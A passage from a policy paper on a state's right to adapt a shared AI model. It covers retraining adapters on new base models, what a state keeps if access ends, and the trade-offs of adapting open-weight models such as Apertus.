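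Retraining takes little computing, but it requires the original text, and the state may no longer have it. A newspaper licence may have expired, or an agency may have destroyed its files as the law required. *Trans-LoRA* (2024) uses synthetic data instead. A language model writes examples that resemble the original training data, and a filter discards poor imitations. The old adapted model then answers the remaining examples, and a new adapter learns from those answers. In tests on Llama and Gemma models, the new adapters performed as well as the old ones and often better.

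This would fit non-release if both base models ran in the enclave. The state would have to train the filter during the first adaptation job, before needing it, because the filter learns from the original data. The synthetic examples might repeat memorised passages, so they should stay in the enclave. If a state's licence has ended, lawyers would have to decide whether the state may keep using what the old adapter learned from the text.

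*PortLLM* (2024) found that an old adapter can sometimes work on a new model without retraining. When adapters were attached to updated versions of the models they were made for, the results were comparable to those from fresh LoRA training. This works because further training of the same model leaves much of its internal structure in place. The method could help after an owner repairs a flaw, but it is less likely to work with a model the owner has trained from scratch. Both papers mainly tested English tasks such as answering questions and solving mathematics problems, so an Icelandic adapter might not transfer as well.

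The right should therefore cover retraining on every new base model, with several months' notice and a period in which both versions run, so that the state can compare them on its own questions. Microsoft's extra year for some fine-tuned models shows that a supplier can do this, although it has to keep paying for machines to run the old version. An owner that discovers a dangerous flaw may need to replace the model within days. The state would then have to use the new model unadapted, with prompts and retrieval, until it had trained and tested a new adapter.

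### What a state keeps if access ends

If the agreement collapses, the beneficiary loses the adapted model and every service that depends on it. It keeps:

- its training text, along with any examples and corrections its own people have written
- its test questions and a record of how each model scored on them
- staff who know how to prepare data and judge the results
- the adapter, if it was allowed to take it home, though this is useless without the base weights
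- the letters, summaries and translations the adapted model has already written, which the owner will probably forbid it to use for training another model

The most expensive of these are also the easiest to reuse. Another model could learn from the answers that Iceland's volunteers corrected or the examples that Swedish public employees prepared. A state should make sure the agreement gives the owner no rights over such material.

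### Adapting an open-weight model instead

Stauffacher argues that a country can have meaningful sovereignty over AI without training a frontier model from scratch. He says adapting open models to national languages, laws, farming and health care gives most of the value for development at a fraction of the cost. Chinese developers publish the weights of several of their leading models. India's national AI programme plans to build applications on open models, according to Dennis and colleagues.

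Nobody can take an open model back from a state that has downloaded it. This worries Özcan and colleagues because the same is true for criminals and hostile governments. A beneficiary with an open model doesn't need most of the terms above, such as an approval deadline, export limit or appeals panel, and it can run an old version for as long as it likes. But it does need its own machines and staff, and a developer that publishes one model doesn't have to publish the next.

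With an open model, the state also escapes the owner's control over how it uses the model. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open models for military purposes, although Meta's licence forbade it. A state could therefore use an open model to build a weapon that the shared model's owner would not allow, though probably with worse results.

EPFL and ETH Zurich, the two universities that made Switzerland's Apertus, published its training data and methods as well as its weights. A language institute could therefore use some of the original data when fine-tuning Apertus to reduce forgetting.

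The main drawback is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap is smaller now, but the best open models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind.

Slow approval could cancel out the shared model's lead. Suppose the shared model is six months ahead of the best open model, and approval and testing take one month longer than adapting the open model at home. The beneficiary's adapted model is then about five months ahead of one it could have made from the open model. If approval and testing take six months longer, the beneficiary gains no lead. An owner could therefore make the right worthless by delaying jobs without refusing any, so the deadline is one of the right's most important terms.

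The table suggests which route suits some of the needs discussed so far, given the present gap.

| Need | Better choice now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nynorsk from licensed newspapers | Open model | The library can train on its own machines and publish the result |
| Swedish administrative writing | Open model | Organisations keep control of their data, and the style doesn't need a frontier model |
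| Better Icelandic in every product | Give the text to model owners | Iceland has already published it under open licences |
| Difficult analysis of secret files in a rare dialect | Shared model with an adapter, if the agency trusts the hardware | The work needs strong reasoning as well as the dialect |
| A weapon the owner refuses to support | Open model | The agreement would forbid it |
| A payment or hospital system that can't stop | Open model at home | The state can't risk losing access |

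These choices could change quickly. If open models caught up, few states would have reason to accept an owner's terms. If the leading companies kept more of their best work private and Chinese developers stopped publishing theirs, an adaptation right would be worth much more.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining technology transfer and training for local staff with rules against spreading dangerous capabilities. An adaptation right could do the same if it came with help to maintain an open model as a backup. The state would use the same training text and test questions for both models, so training the second adapter would add little to the cost. The state would also be in a stronger position in any dispute, because losing the shared model would leave it with a worse service instead of none.
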